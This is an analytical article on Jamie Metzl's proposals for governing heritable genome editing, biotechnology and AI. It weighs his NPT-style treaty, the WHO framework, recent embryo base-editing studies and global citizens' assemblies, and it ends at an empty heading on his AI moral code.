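# Jamie Metzl's proposals for governing genetic engineering, biotechnology and AI

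## Who Jamie Metzl is and what he wants governed

Jamie Metzl (born 1968) is an American writer on technology and a former US national security official. Since 2008 he has argued that countries need common rules for human genetic engineering, and he has gradually widened the argument to biotechnology in general and to artificial intelligence. He has proposed a treaty, a worldwide public conversation, a shared moral code and a new United Nations body. He bases all of these proposals on his view that humans are gaining the power to rewrite biology faster than they are building institutions that can handle it.

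Metzl came to genetics from foreign policy. He has a doctorate in Southeast Asian history and a law degree, and he worked as a United Nations human rights officer in Cambodia. From 1997 to 1999 he served on the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. He then worked at the State Department and later on the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In 2008, while executive vice president of the Asia Society, a non-profit in New York, he published *Brave New World War* in the journal *Democracy*. That June he testified to the House subcommittee on terrorism, nonproliferation and trade, where he presented genetic engineering as a possible arms race. The transcript is in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Genetics and Other Human Modification Technologies* (2008).

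Metzl made the case to general readers in his book *Hacking Darwin* (2019). That year the World Health Organization (WHO) appointed him to its expert committee on human genome editing, which later wrote a governance framework. *Superconvergence* (2024) covered AI alongside genetics and biotechnology; Kirkus Reviews (2024) summarised its starting point as three technological revolutions arriving at once. Metzl named OpenAI's model GPT-5 as his co-author on *The AI Ten Commandments* (2026), which proposes a moral code.

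Metzl also has a stake in the industry whose regulation he writes about. He invests in biotechnology and helped set up the WisdomTree BioRevolution fund, where he is Special Strategist. He sits on the advisory boards of several biotechnology companies, according to Singularity University, where he lectures. Vail Symposium's *Jamie Metzl*, a biography from before June 2024, lists Genomic Prediction, which tests the genes of IVF embryos, as one of these companies. This is relevant to his arguments against bans, since a ban on embryo selection would directly hurt the company.

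### Somatic editing, heritable editing and embryo selection

Somatic editing changes DNA in a patient's non-reproductive cells, so the patient's children do not inherit the change. In 2025 American doctors gave a newborn a gene-editing treatment designed for that one child. The news aggregator Feedbagel, in *Base editing in human embryos corrects some mutations but introduces others*, calls it the first custom gene-editing therapy performed inside a living person.

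Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, and the change can pass to later generations. The first babies from edited embryos were born in China in 2018, after secret work by the biophysicist He Jiankui. Metzl (2019) called the work unethical in *The genetics revolution is already here and has major national security implications*. He also thought a more careful and open team would have done much the same thing within a few years.

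In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs and tests a few cells from each embryo, and the parents choose which embryo to implant, without any change to its DNA. Metzl told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in 2008 that about three quarters of American IVF clinics already offered such tests, for conditions including cystic fibrosis and Tay-Sachs disease, and that parents also used them to choose a child's sex. He expected parents to rely on selection more as clinics learned to read more from an embryo's DNA. Parents can only choose among the embryos they have, though, while gene editing could in principle add a variant that neither parent carries.

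Heritable editing is the most contested of these practices, and until recently the tools were too crude for it. The standard tool, CRISPR, cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to rejoin them, which human embryos do badly. When Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University tried CRISPR on embryos, it mostly failed and deleted large sections of chromosomes, sometimes whole chromosomes, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026).

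In June 2026 Egli and his colleagues released a study of base editing, which swaps one DNA letter for another without cutting through both strands. The method avoided the large chromosomal abnormalities. Palmgren (2026), in *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely*, reports that some embryos still end up as mosaics, with the edit in only some of their cells, and that the editor also changes DNA at unintended sites. Egli told Zimmer (2026), in *The New York Times*, that he was not suggesting clinics would use the method tomorrow.

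Metzl discussed the study in a 2026 essay and agreed that it did not justify clinical use. He argued that many of the old objections to editing embryos were about imprecise tools and weaken as the tools improve, so people then have to decide whether they want embryo editing at all. That seems right if the tools improve, but editing still produces mosaic embryos and unintended changes, so safety remains a substantial objection.

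### Why he thinks national rules are not enough

Metzl's argument begins with convergence, his claim that genetics, biotechnology and AI speed one another up and that governments should therefore treat them as connected. He made an early version of this claim to Congress in 2008, saying that seven fields, including nanoscience, information technology and cognitive science, were reinforcing one another and would make engineering human reproduction inevitable. He now makes a broader claim in Hachette Book Group's *Q&A with Superconvergence author Jamie Metzl*, where he says that most technologies are embedded in all the others, so progress happens in all areas.

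For example, in *CRISPR-GPT for agentic automation of gene-editing experiments* (2025), Qu, Huang and colleagues describe an assistant they built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. It helps a researcher choose an editing system, design the guide molecules that steer the editor to its target, and analyse the results. Junior researchers new to gene editing used it to switch off four genes in human lung cancer cells and turn on two in melanoma cells. AI shortened the time a beginner needs to do competent gene editing, so more people can do it.

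This supports a modest form of convergence. It doesn't show that AI will bring enhanced children any sooner, since an AI assistant can plan edits without identifying which ones would make a person more intelligent. It also doesn't follow that technologies that speed one another up should be governed together. Metzl himself compares AI to electricity, and countries have mostly regulated the things electricity runs, such as medical devices and cars, under separate rules. The connection gives regulators a reason to talk to each other, but whether they need shared institutions depends on the rest of his argument.

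In his 2014 post *If GMOs worry you, what will you think of genetically modified humans?*, Metzl wrote that the science was advancing exponentially, people's imagination linearly, and policy "glacially, if that". In 2026 he still thought governance was advancing far more slowly than the science.

His record in forecasting that science is mixed. In the spring of 2008 he wrote that some people might be able to control key aspects of human evolution "perhaps even within a decade". Gene-edited babies were born ten years later, and he deserves credit for that forecast because CRISPR editing did not exist when he wrote. But he also expected doctors to insert artificial chromosomes into embryos "in the near future". By the June hearing he had moved this to "the more distant future", and researchers then took a different approach.

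Another problem is that the benefits and harms come from the same tools. In Upworthy Science's *Our Genetically Engineered Future Is Closer Than You Think*, Metzl writes that the methods which cure disease will also make abuse possible, sometimes by parents who mean well. Brad Sherman, the congressman who chaired the 2008 hearing, compared the problem to nuclear technology, where a reactor can generate electricity or make plutonium for weapons, and a legitimate programme can serve as cover for an illegitimate one. If genetics works this way, a government can't ban the dangerous technology without also banning the useful one. It has to regulate uses instead, which is harder to do and much harder to check.

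Competition discourages restraint. Metzl told Congress that individuals, companies and states chase even small advantages, and that he could not see why genetics would be an exception. This is a collective action problem, because everyone might gain if all held back, but each has a reason not to. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, applies the same idea to AI, where some leaders of the race say they want to slow down but no one wants to do so unless everyone does. As Fountain's title indicates, gene-editing scientists did slow down. People in this field have therefore sometimes resisted competitive pressure, a possibility that Metzl's stronger statements, such as that competition pushes the species forward "at warp speed", barely allow for.

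Metzl concludes that no country can manage the problem alone, because knowledge moves easily and researchers can take it wherever the rules are loosest. Poorer countries may even loosen their rules to attract the work.

In *The designer baby debate could start a war*, an extract from *Hacking Darwin*, Metzl argues that a country that wanted to keep its population genetically unaltered would need a police state to enforce a ban on embryo selection and heritable editing. Its citizens could get these services abroad, so it would have to test people as they entered. But a test can't reveal an edit unless officials have a record of the person's original genome, and hardly anyone has one. The country would also have to give every arriving woman of fertile age a pregnancy test, followed by prenatal blood tests and perhaps a polygraph.

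This argument works well against a country that wants complete genetic isolation, but most bans have more limited goals. A country can forbid its own clinics to edit embryos, accept that a few citizens will travel, and still get most of what it wanted. Countries treat many other medical services that are legal next door in roughly the same way. The argument is stronger if edited people become common, or if a country regards any change to the shared gene pool as an injury to itself.

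### The genetic arms race

Metzl worked out what competition between states might look like in his 2008 essay. He begins with soldiers who need one hour of sleep a night or see as well as the best sharpshooter, and he asks whether other countries would wait 30 years to learn the consequences before doing the same. Metzl then supposes that China develops people who are better at innovation, work longer hours and have sharper senses. The United States, Europe and others would have three choices:

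- do nothing, and perhaps watch their relative position decline;
- start enhancing their own people to keep up;
- try to make China stop.

Metzl thinks each of these options would go badly. Doing nothing would become harder to defend as the gap grew, copying China would itself be the arms race, and stopping China could mean armed intervention. He calls the trigger a "genetic Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957.

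By the June hearing he had added a fourth choice, some form of global governance, and described it as probably the least bad of the four. His argument for international rules is therefore that the alternatives look worse, and how bad they look depends heavily on forecasts.

Metzl's biggest forecast is that enhancement will work well enough to matter in competition between states. In his written testimony, he was careful to say that the dilemma arises only if the enhanced abilities prove "competitively decisive". He also acknowledged that most human traits come from a complex mix of genes and environment, though he thought this would affect when the breakthroughs came, not whether they would. *The Genetics of Fear*, a reply in the same journal, *Democracy*, objected that he overestimates what genetic engineering can do in humans and ignores other, more immediate ways to enhance human biology.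 So far the critic has the stronger case, because the best published work on embryos in 2026 changes single DNA letters, with errors, and is a long way from engineering a more inventive workforce.

The scenario is also a forecast that rivals would react at once. Unlike a warhead, which is dangerous as soon as it is finished, an enhanced embryo needs about twenty years to become a soldier or an engineer, so other countries would have a long time to watch. Metzl can answer that this delay is the problem, because a country that waits for proof starts a generation behind. The scenario doesn't establish whether the delay would lead to panic or patience.

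The scenario also assumes that some state will want to go first. At the 2008 hearing, Richard Hayes, who ran the Center for Genetics and Society, an organization that campaigns for oversight of these technologies, presented a survey of national policies. Of the 30 countries then in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, 83 percent had banned heritable genetic modification and none had explicitly approved it. This counts against the theory that states will compete to get ahead, although a country gives up little by banning what nobody can yet do, and Hayes added that most countries worldwide had no policy at all. Metzl conceded at the hearing that states might not be the ones pushing hardest.

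Some of Metzl's premises are already true. Clinics select embryos, gene-edited children have been alive since 2018, national rules differ, and know-how crosses borders. These facts show that countries will disagree about heritable editing and interfere with each other, but not that an arms race will follow.

Metzl returned to the scenario in 2019 from the perspective of a country that has opted out. It can accept the consequences of its principles, or hold out until its talented people start leaving and then vote to opt in. It can also try to limit what other countries do, starting with persuasion and moving through alliances and sanctions to military force. He imagines a Central Asian country that has become a centre for aggressive embryo enhancement and refuses to stop. Force is at least conceivable in that case, and he points out that states have invaded one another for much less. But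 he leaves open whether the United States would fight a country as strong as China over it.

### Between a ban and free use

Despite his alarm, Metzl does not want heritable editing outlawed, because he thinks the medical benefits are real and large. In the 2026 essay, he describes his position as "neither unrestricted genetic engineering nor permanent prohibition". He wants broad public dialogue, international cooperation, transparent governance, responsible regulation, the sharing of best practice, and widely accepted social norms, meaning standards of conduct that need not be written into law. He says the same questions arise for AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems.

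Someone can oppose a permanent ban and still support a ban today. Metzl refuses to treat the Columbia study as clearance for clinical use, which suggests that he would keep embryo editing out of clinics for now. But his list contains only ways of making decisions. In it, he does not say which edits a regulator should allow, what level of safety would be enough, or who could lift a temporary ban. He was more definite in 2008, when he suggested that a treaty might forbid any genetic change that a child could pass on.

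## The proposed treaty on human genetic engineering and the WHO framework

The treaty is the oldest of Metzl's proposals. In his 2008 essay, he named it the Genetic Heritage Safeguard Treaty and modelled it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970. Under the NPT, five countries that already had nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised to help the others with peaceful nuclear energy, and in exchange the others agreed not to acquire weapons. Metzl wanted a similar exchange of scientific help for limits on altering human genes.

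Metzl told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was only the best model he could think of. Sherman, the hearing's chairman, asked why he hadn't started from the treaty on biological weapons. Metzl answered that the NPT deals with a technology that can do great good as well as great harm, so its negotiators had faced the problem he cared about. He also thought the treaty had worked fairly well. South Africa and Ukraine gave up their weapons and Libya renounced a secret programme, although Pakistan passed on its know-how and India won exemptions without signing.

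Sherman pointed out a gap in the analogy. The NPT separates countries with nuclear weapons from countries without them, so a few countries can keep control of the riskiest steps while the rest still get power stations. A genetics treaty might have only one class of member. It would then have to either allow a technique everywhere or ban it everywhere, and a ban would deny every country the benefits.

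### What the members would do

Metzl's outline has these parts:

- States that know more about genetics share basic science with the other members.
- In return, all members accept common protocols. His examples are a ban on reproductive cloning and a rule that changes to an embryo's DNA must not be inheritable.
- Each member passes laws to enforce the treaty at home before it ratifies.
- Members stop giving research grants to institutions in non-member states. Their own students might get priority for genetics programmes abroad, and students from non-member states might find these programmes closed.
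- States that allow systematic violations on their territory might face stiff economic sanctions.
- An international committee of experts and ethicists reports every year on human genetic engineering, both worldwide and country by country.
- Members renegotiate the basic rules at intervals, including the list of abuses, because the science will change.

Metzl presented the proposed treaty as a sketch. At the hearing, he said it was premature to draft such a treaty because nobody could yet make the designer babies that worried people. He instead asked Congress for a commission on the national security side of genetics, and said the discussion might lead to an outcome unconnected to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

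Sherman asked how close a member could come to a forbidden act. Some read the NPT as letting a country legally master the whole nuclear fuel cycle and stop a few months short of a bomb. Metzl replied that a genetics treaty should restrict applications and mostly leave research alone, since knowledge "will find a way" and researchers would describe their work as curing disease. Sherman said he was "a little scared of that". Metzl is probably right that a treaty can't forbid the research, because the same experiments lead to treatments, but every member could then legally learn almost everything it needed to break the rules.

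### A clinic outside the treaty

Most of the provisions would have little effect on a fertility clinic in a non-member state that edits embryos for patients who fly in from member states.

| Provision | Effect on the clinic |
| --- | --- |
| Shared basic science | Its country gets no official help, but the clinic can still read published research |
| Common rules and bans | None, because they bind only members |
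| Members' own laws | None on the clinic itself. A member could punish its own patients or doctors for what they do abroad, but Metzl doesn't ask for this |
| Loss of grants and student places | Hurts the country's universities, while the clinic lives on patients' fees |
| Sanctions | Unclear, since a non-member has made no promise to break |
| Yearly report | The committee could name the country, if it learned about the clinic |
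| Renegotiation | None |

The pressure the treaty would put on the clinic's government therefore depends on how much that government has to lose. A country with ambitious universities might close the clinic to get its grants back. A poor country that receives few grants would have little reason to, and Metzl expected countries like this to loosen their rules.

If the clinic were in a member state, local law would forbid what it does, and the government would risk sanctions for ignoring it. But Metzl describes no inspectorate to find such a clinic. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites under the NPT, and Sherman noted that genetics has no such agency. Metzl's expert committee would write reports, but he gives it no power to enter laboratories.

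Henry Greely, the Stanford law professor who wrote the 2008 reply in *Democracy*, thought states could easily cheat on the treaty. States have hidden reactors and banks of centrifuges, which are large and complicated. Genetic engineering would need at most a small laboratory and an IVF clinic, both cheap and common. This is the best argument against the treaty. Inspectors wouldn't solve the problem, because they would have to tell an illegal embryo edit from the legal work that the same clinic does every day.

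In his written testimony, Metzl added that private groups might do the work from ships in international waters, or even from platforms in space. He wrote that an international agreement would establish norms that could be enforced there, but didn't say by whom.

Patients do travel for treatments like this, such as "three-person IVF", in which a doctor combines the parents' DNA with an egg from a donor who has healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The United States prohibits the procedure. In November 2026 the Center for Genetics and Society's *Genetically engineered babies are banned* carried a summary of an investigation by the news site STAT, which found that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer the procedure to foreign patients.

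### Can an edited embryo have unedited children?

Metzl thought countries could agree fairly easily that germline changes should not be inheritable. Complying with such a rule seems much harder. Every later cell copies an edit made to a one-cell embryo, including the cells that eventually make eggs or sperm. A clinic would have to make a change that works in the rest of the body but disappears from those cells.

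Metzl mentions two ways to make germline changes non-inheritable. One is a chromosome with built-in instructions that stop the change from passing to the next generation. The other is an artificial chromosome with chemical switches that turn particular genes on or off. A switch alone doesn't prevent inheritance, because a child can inherit a gene that is switched off. Built-in instructions might work for an extra chromosome, which a cell could in principle discard. They would not help with an edit to one of the embryo's own genes, since the cell has no spare copy of the original. Metzl told Congress that the expertise to make germline changes non-inheritable already existed, but he cited no experiment in humans.

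Epigenetic editing comes closer to what Metzl wanted. It changes the proteins and small molecules that control when genes are active and leaves the DNA sequence alone. According to WHO's *Human Genome Editing* (2021), the governance framework that his committee wrote, few if any such changes would be inherited, even if an early embryo were edited, because the body resets them as it forms eggs and sperm. But epigenetic editing can't correct a faulty DNA sequence. The changes can also be hard to detect, which would add to the difficulty of enforcing a treaty.

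With current methods, Metzl's rule would ban nearly all editing of embryos for pregnancy. That fits poorly with his later opposition to permanent prohibition, unless the members relaxed the rule during the regular renegotiations.

### Objections to the treaty

Metzl raised two objections to his own proposal in the essay. The first is that countries should settle their own standards before negotiating international ones. He agreed this was logical but thought the science was moving too fast to wait. That reply looks weaker now than it did in 2008. Base editing of embryos arrived 18 years later and still isn't ready for patients, so countries had time to write their own laws. Many rich countries had already done so by the time he testified.

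His other objection is that opponents of genetic research would use the treaty's enforcement powers to block legitimate work, as religious opponents of stem-cell research had done in the United States. Metzl called this a real danger but replied that the treaty would have to stay permissive, because the most advanced countries would leave if enforcement became too aggressive. This should reassure scientists, but it also means that the countries best able to engineer people, which an arms-race treaty most needs to restrain, would have the most influence over the rules.

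Greely was not reassured, because treatment and enhancement use the same techniques. Governments would have to supervise thousands of laboratories, which he thought would almost certainly slow down treatments. He also objected that Metzl would leave the contentious decisions to a panel of experts and ethicists, which few governments would accept. This misreads Metzl's essay, in which the panel only reports and the rules come up for renegotiation. At the hearing, though, Metzl described a committee that would also re-examine the treaty's basic tenets, which is closer to what Greely objected to.

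Greely preferred national regulation because he thought one country's work in human genetics does little harm to others. Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society replied in their exchange of letters, *All in the Genes* (2008), that similar rules were already working well in more than four dozen countries. This is a good reply to the charge that regulation is unworkable, but it also supports Greely's position, since countries that can regulate well on their own have less need of a new treaty.

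Another criticism, from the Center for Genetics and Society's *Book Review* of *Hacking Darwin*, is that Metzl declares global bans impossible and never mentions an existing treaty, the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997. The convention binds the countries that ratify it. It allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of any descendants.

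That complaint applies to the 2019 book but not to the 2008 essay. In the essay, Metzl names the convention, quotes its rule on descendants and notes that only 21 of the Council's 41 members had ratified it. But he doesn't call it binding. He lists it with a non-binding UNESCO declaration and a non-binding UN resolution on cloning, and says that all existing agreements lack consensus and enforcement power, with a partial exception for Europe.

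Metzl therefore knew about the convention and understated its value. Its rule on descendants is almost the same as the one he proposed. His treaty would have added incentives, penalties and members outside Europe. The wider membership matters most, because neither the United States nor China has joined the convention, and WHO counted only 29 ratifications in 2021.

Metzl still favored treaties after 2008. Delhez (2020), reviewing *Hacking Darwin*, reports that he wanted international treaties to regulate genetic engineering, as they do nuclear weapons. He could hold this view and still think a global ban impossible, since a treaty can set conditions on genetic engineering without banning all of it.

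### The WHO committee

WHO set up its expert committee in December 2018, after news that He Jiankui had edited embryos for couples in which the man had HIV, hoping to make their children resistant to the virus. The committee notes that washing the sperm would have been a reasonable alternative. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine without a licence, because China had no specific offence for editing embryos at the time, though it has since created one.

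The committee had 18 members and worked for two years. It was not asked to judge whether editing is safe or effective. Its framework is mostly a guide for people who have to write or repair rules, whether they run a hospital or a ministry. For each kind of editing, the committee lists questions to settle:

- Will the country permit it, and what are the penalties if not?
- How can someone report a violation?
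- Can a doctor do the work in another country without being punished at home?
- Who will follow the health of edited children, possibly for generations?

It then goes through the available tools, including laws, court rulings, conditions on research funding, professional licences, patents and the policies of scientific journals. A companion volume has nine recommendations on registries of gene-editing research, ways to report unsafe or illegal work, research and medical travel, intellectual property, and public education and engagement.

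Countries do not sign the WHO framework and face no penalty for ignoring it. The committee writes that it can encourage a coordinated global approach but "cannot mandate" one. Metzl's treaty would create obligations between states, while the framework is advice for anyone with some control over the work. The framework also covers somatic editing in detail, partly because the committee had heard evidence about clinics that sell unproven treatments.

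In the case of the foreign clinic, a doctor's home country could make it a crime to edit embryos abroad, and the doctor's licensing body could also act. An insurer could refuse cover, a company that owns a patent on an editing tool could refuse to license it for embryos, and a colleague could report the clinic. None of these steps requires the clinic's own government to sign anything, so the framework offers more ways than the treaty to put pressure on the people involved. But the framework does not oblige any of these people or institutions to act.

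Existing rules are sometimes enough to stop heritable editing. In 2019 the Russian geneticist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos for women with HIV. When he couldn't find willing couples, he suggested dwarfism, deafness or blindness as other targets. Russia's health ministry pointed to a 2012 decree on assisted reproduction, called heritable editing premature and said it would not approve his plans. The United States stops clinical trials of heritable editing with a clause in its spending law that bars the Food and Drug Administration from reviewing applications for them. Congress has to renew the clause every year.

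The committee also discusses moratoria, or temporary bans, but does not call for one. It says they work better when the reasons for them are clear and they have either milestones for lifting them or a fixed expiry date. Otherwise a temporary ban can become hard to end, because nobody knows who has the authority to end it.

The framework gives the collective view of the committee's 18 members, so it is poor evidence of what Metzl thinks. It is more cautious about heritable editing than he usually is. The committee writes that the potential harms must be fully understood before anyone considers clinical use, and that an edit should recreate a DNA sequence already common in the family or population, which would exclude most enhancement. It also reminds prospective parents that embryo selection, donated eggs or sperm, and adoption may be safer and cheaper.

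In *Our WHO Expert Committee Report on Human Genome Editing*, Metzl writes that an age of genetically engineered humans has already begun, and he describes existing regulatory systems as inadequate. The framework is milder, saying that some of the necessary structures exist and may need reinforcing, and that others are missing. Metzl and the committee agree most closely on public engagement, which he calls a cornerstone of the report. WHO says that all committee members, including Metzl, declared their business interests and that it found none of them significant.

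### Embryo editing since the framework

In 2019, while the committee was still at work, WHO opened the first phase of a registry for gene-editing trials, one of the things the committee wanted. The science has moved further, and Egli's base-editing study appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026), from IOCB Prague, which took part in the research, explains that the researchers used both CRISPR and base editing on two well-studied genes, PCSK9, which affects cholesterol, and HBG, which helps make a form of haemoglobin. They then compared how well the embryos repaired the damage. The embryos repaired it better after base editing.

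The team also grew stem cells from edited six-day-old embryos, which gave them enough DNA to study the effects in detail. The first author, Štěpán Jeřábek, said the aim was to understand DNA repair and not to develop a way of modifying embryos.

Under Metzl's treaty this would count as research, which members could freely do and share. It is also the sort of work Sherman worried about, since it brings anyone who reads it closer to the forbidden application. Other laboratories have the method too. The University of Cambridge reports that its scientists used base editing in human embryos to study NANOG, a gene an embryo needs to start forming the body.

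Scientists reacted to Egli's study with some alarm. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* quotes Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, as saying "The cat's out of the bag." The biologist Paul Knoepfler's *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026) calls for a temporary moratorium on heritable editing. Greely, who had dismissed Metzl's fears in 2008, told reporters he was worried that wealthy people might now try base editing on embryos, according to Wang (2026), *人类胚胎首次实现精准基因编辑*. He had once argued that a small laboratory and an IVF clinic would be enough to cheat on a treaty, and the same facilities would be enough to edit embryos for a wealthy customer.

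Several companies are already interested:

- Manhattan Project, which Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli founded, says it will edit embryos only to prevent disease, NPR (2025) reported.
- Bootstrap Bio was raising money in June 2025 for embryo editing that could also enhance desirable traits, according to Bloomberg's *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025).
- Preventive, which Lucas Harrington runs, has been looking for places that allow embryo editing, the Center for Genetics and Society reports.

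He Jiankui also wants to return to the field. He has said that American investors were providing several million dollars and that he plans a laboratory in the United States, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*.

None of these companies is close to offering edited babies. Greely said in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* (2025) that Harrington would first need to do a lot of research on embryos in dishes. But a clinic outside the treaty would begin with a search like Preventive's, in which a company from a restrictive country looks for a permissive one. Even if the United States joined Metzl's treaty, its new laws wouldn't stop Preventive abroad unless Congress wrote them to cover what Americans do in other countries.

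In his 2026 essay, Metzl complains that "far too little has happened" since the WHO report. The companies' plans support his complaint. But he doesn't say which of the committee's recommendations governments have neglected, so it is hard to tell whether the advice was poor or countries ignored it. In 2008 he thought a treaty was premature because nobody could make designer babies. He no longer mentions a treaty, even though companies are now raising money to try to make them.

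## Public deliberation and a shared moral code

Metzl still asks for a worldwide public conversation, though he no longer asks for the treaty. He called for such a conversation in *Homo Sapiens 2.0?* (2016), a post introducing his TechCrunch article of the same name. In his 2026 essay, he writes that he has been asking for this "species-wide dialogue" for decades.

The conversation would connect people around the world with different backgrounds and levels of education. Metzl wants it to include firm opponents of genetic enhancement, people who see it as a cure for everything, and the large majority who don't know it has begun. He points out that nobody held such a discussion at the start of the industrial or nuclear age, and thinks one might have prevented some terrible outcomes. He wants to start early because the subject is so divisive that the chance to discuss it won't last long.

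Metzl's main argument is that if a small group changes the course of human evolution without consulting everyone else, even with good intentions, the public will turn against genetics as a whole and the medical benefits will be lost. He admits that a public conversation is also risky, since opponents could use it to organise against research on cancer and other diseases, but he thinks leaving people out would be far worse.

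Some evidence supports this. Scientific American's *Should We Alter the Human Genome?*, an opinion essay from early 2020, traces decades of distrust of genetically modified organisms to the lack of public involvement when biotechnology was new. Croydon's *In It Together* (2022) cites Japanese surveys in which disapproval of editing fertilised human eggs rose from 12 percent in 2018 to 29 percent in 2019, after the news about He Jiankui. So secret work probably can turn people against a technology. It is much less clear whether earlier public discussion would have prevented this, because people might have been just as shocked after years of it.

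The backlash argument also gives researchers a reason to consult the public, but not to accept a refusal. The Scientific American essay goes further than Metzl by leaving the public to decide whether anyone should ever engineer future children, however long that takes and whatever the effect on research.

Metzl is much vaguer about how the conversation would work. He doesn't say who would convene it, how to choose the participants, what happens if they disagree, or why a government should follow the result. In an interview with The Creative Penn, a podcast for writers, he describes governance as something everyone does by learning about a technology, talking to people nearby, and telling politicians and businesses what they want. He compares this to the campaign against slavery, which he says began with a handful of people in Cambridge.

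A movement like that doesn't need a convener, but its campaigners agreed on what they wanted, and in Britain Parliament made it law. The people in Metzl's conversation would want opposite things, and he doesn't name any body that would have to act on what they said.

### A global citizens' assembly

Others have worked out many of these details. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people chosen by lot study a question, discuss it and make recommendations. Ireland held assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion before it changed its laws. In *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing* (2020), Dryzek, Nicol, Niemeyer and colleagues proposed the first assembly with members from around the world.

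The organisers would choose at least 100 people by stratified random sampling, to give the assembly a broad spread of nationalities, cultures, religions, ages, incomes and levels of education, and a mix of men and women. Some members could come from national forums on the same subject, so that they already knew something about it. Members would hear from experts and advocates, talk in small groups with a facilitator, and then all meet to write a report. Their first question might be whether there should be any global principles for regulating genome editing.

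| | Metzl's conversation | The assembly of Dryzek and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convener | He names none | A consortium of universities and groups that run public consultations |
| Funding | He doesn't say | Bodies with no material stake, such as WHO, foundations and research councils |
| Participants | Everyone, in principle | At least 100 people, by stratified random sampling |
| Length | Open-ended | A week or more, and organisers could repeat it with new members |
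| Disagreement | He gives no procedure | Facilitated discussion, but no voting rule |
| Force of the result | He doesn't say | None in law. The report would try to influence UN bodies, governments and the public |

The assembly's designers expect members to reach a high level of agreement, and think any remaining disagreement will at least reveal cultural differences. They leave out local matters such as British research on embryos. The assembly's 100 members are also a small group to represent the world. If seats were allocated by population, each member would represent about 80 million people, and most countries would have no member.

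The global assembly seems never to have met. CRISPR Medicine News' *Genome editing must be democratised say leading scientists and practitioners* reported that the organisers had no launch date, partly because of COVID-19, and were still looking for partners and money. An American partner then announced in CSPO's *Public Deliberations on Human Genome Editing* that the assembly would take place in autumn 2021. By 2022 the planned size had become "between 24–100 participants", according to *Global Citizens' Assembly on Genome Editing* (2021), an entry in Participedia's database of public consultations. The entry lists no results. A later article, *Anticipation in the biosciences and the human right to science*, calls the assembly "yet-to-be-implemented".

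Some of the national forums did take place. An Australian jury met for five days in June 2021 to discuss when human genome editing might be acceptable. According to the project's report, *Genome editing*, the jury's important outcome was the policy questions it identified, which a first step like this could not easily answer. The project received $460,631 from an Australian medical research fund, according to the Centre for Law and Genetics' *Genome Editing*. A worldwide version would presumably cost far more, because it would need interpreters and many flights.

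The British jury addressed a narrower question, whether the government should in any circumstances consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious genetic conditions. It met for four days in September 2022. According to Involve's *(When) should we allow genome editing?*, the 22 jurors were all patients, relatives or carers affected by genetic disorders. Involve, which helped to run the jury, published the jury's recommendations. But Network23's *What's the use of the UK Citizens jury on human embryo editing?* (2024) found that a promised briefing for policymakers had still not appeared, and that it was unclear who, if anyone, had received the results.

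Jurors with a genetic disorder in the family may well see embryo editing differently from jurors drawn by lot, and there are good arguments for hearing from both. Anyone who organised Metzl's conversation would have to decide how much weight to give each group, and that decision could determine the outcome.

### Has Metzl already decided the answer?

Pete Shanks, who reviewed *Hacking Darwin* for the Center for Genetics and Society, thinks Metzl wants a discussion that reaches Metzl's own conclusion. Shanks cites a story from the start of the book in which a woman at one of Metzl's talks asks whether he would genetically engineer his own children. In Shanks's telling, Metzl doesn't immediately say yes but asks the audience a series of questions that lead them towards supporting the practice, and then announces that everyone must decide together.

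Metzl's own writing mostly supports this charge. His 2016 article opens by saying that new tools will let people alter their future children if they choose to, and adds, "For some very good reasons, we will." Hsu (2016) reposted that opening in *Homo Sapiens 2.0?*. In another passage, which the Lifeboat Foundation's *Homo Sapiens 2.0?* reproduces, Metzl calls the outcome inevitable and only the timing uncertain. In an older post, *Our Conversation of Genetic Modification must be Evidence-Based*, he wanted a dialogue to set "basic rules of the road" but thought it was already too late for blanket opposition. People who join a conversation on these terms can't really discuss whether to edit embryos, only how to do it.

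In his defence, Metzl invites committed opponents and accepts that they might win support. A person with strong views can also call for a fair debate, as long as someone else runs it. In his 2026 essay he is more open, now treating whether people want embryo editing as an unsettled question, although he still rejects permanent prohibition. Shanks's criticism would be much weaker if Metzl said he would accept a "no".

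Others in the field also worry about how much the people who set the questions influence the answers. In *A Reset for Bioethics*, the organisers of a 2025 international summit on genome editing ask for a wider range of questions and an end to discussions that put science and technology first.

In its reply to the 2016 article, The New Atlantis, a magazine often critical of biotechnology, objected to the subject of the conversation. It warned that plans to redesign the human species had led eugenicists and totalitarian governments to violate people's rights. The magazine preferred to discuss how to ensure that gene therapy treats "actual patients suffering from actual diseases", perhaps including unborn children at risk of genetic disease. It did not call for a ban on all heritable therapy, which it suggested could also sacrifice patients to somebody's vision of the species.

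The article partly answers this with Metzl's point that the tools for curing disease also let people choose other traits, so a discussion that starts with patients will extend to those traits too. That is a fair point about the technology, but The New Atlantis calls for a line between therapy and control over descendants, and Metzl doesn't propose one. The British jury's question suggests that the narrower subject is easier to work with. Its 22 members could study embryo editing for serious conditions in four days, but it is hard to imagine them doing the same for the future of human evolution.

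### *The AI Ten Commandments*

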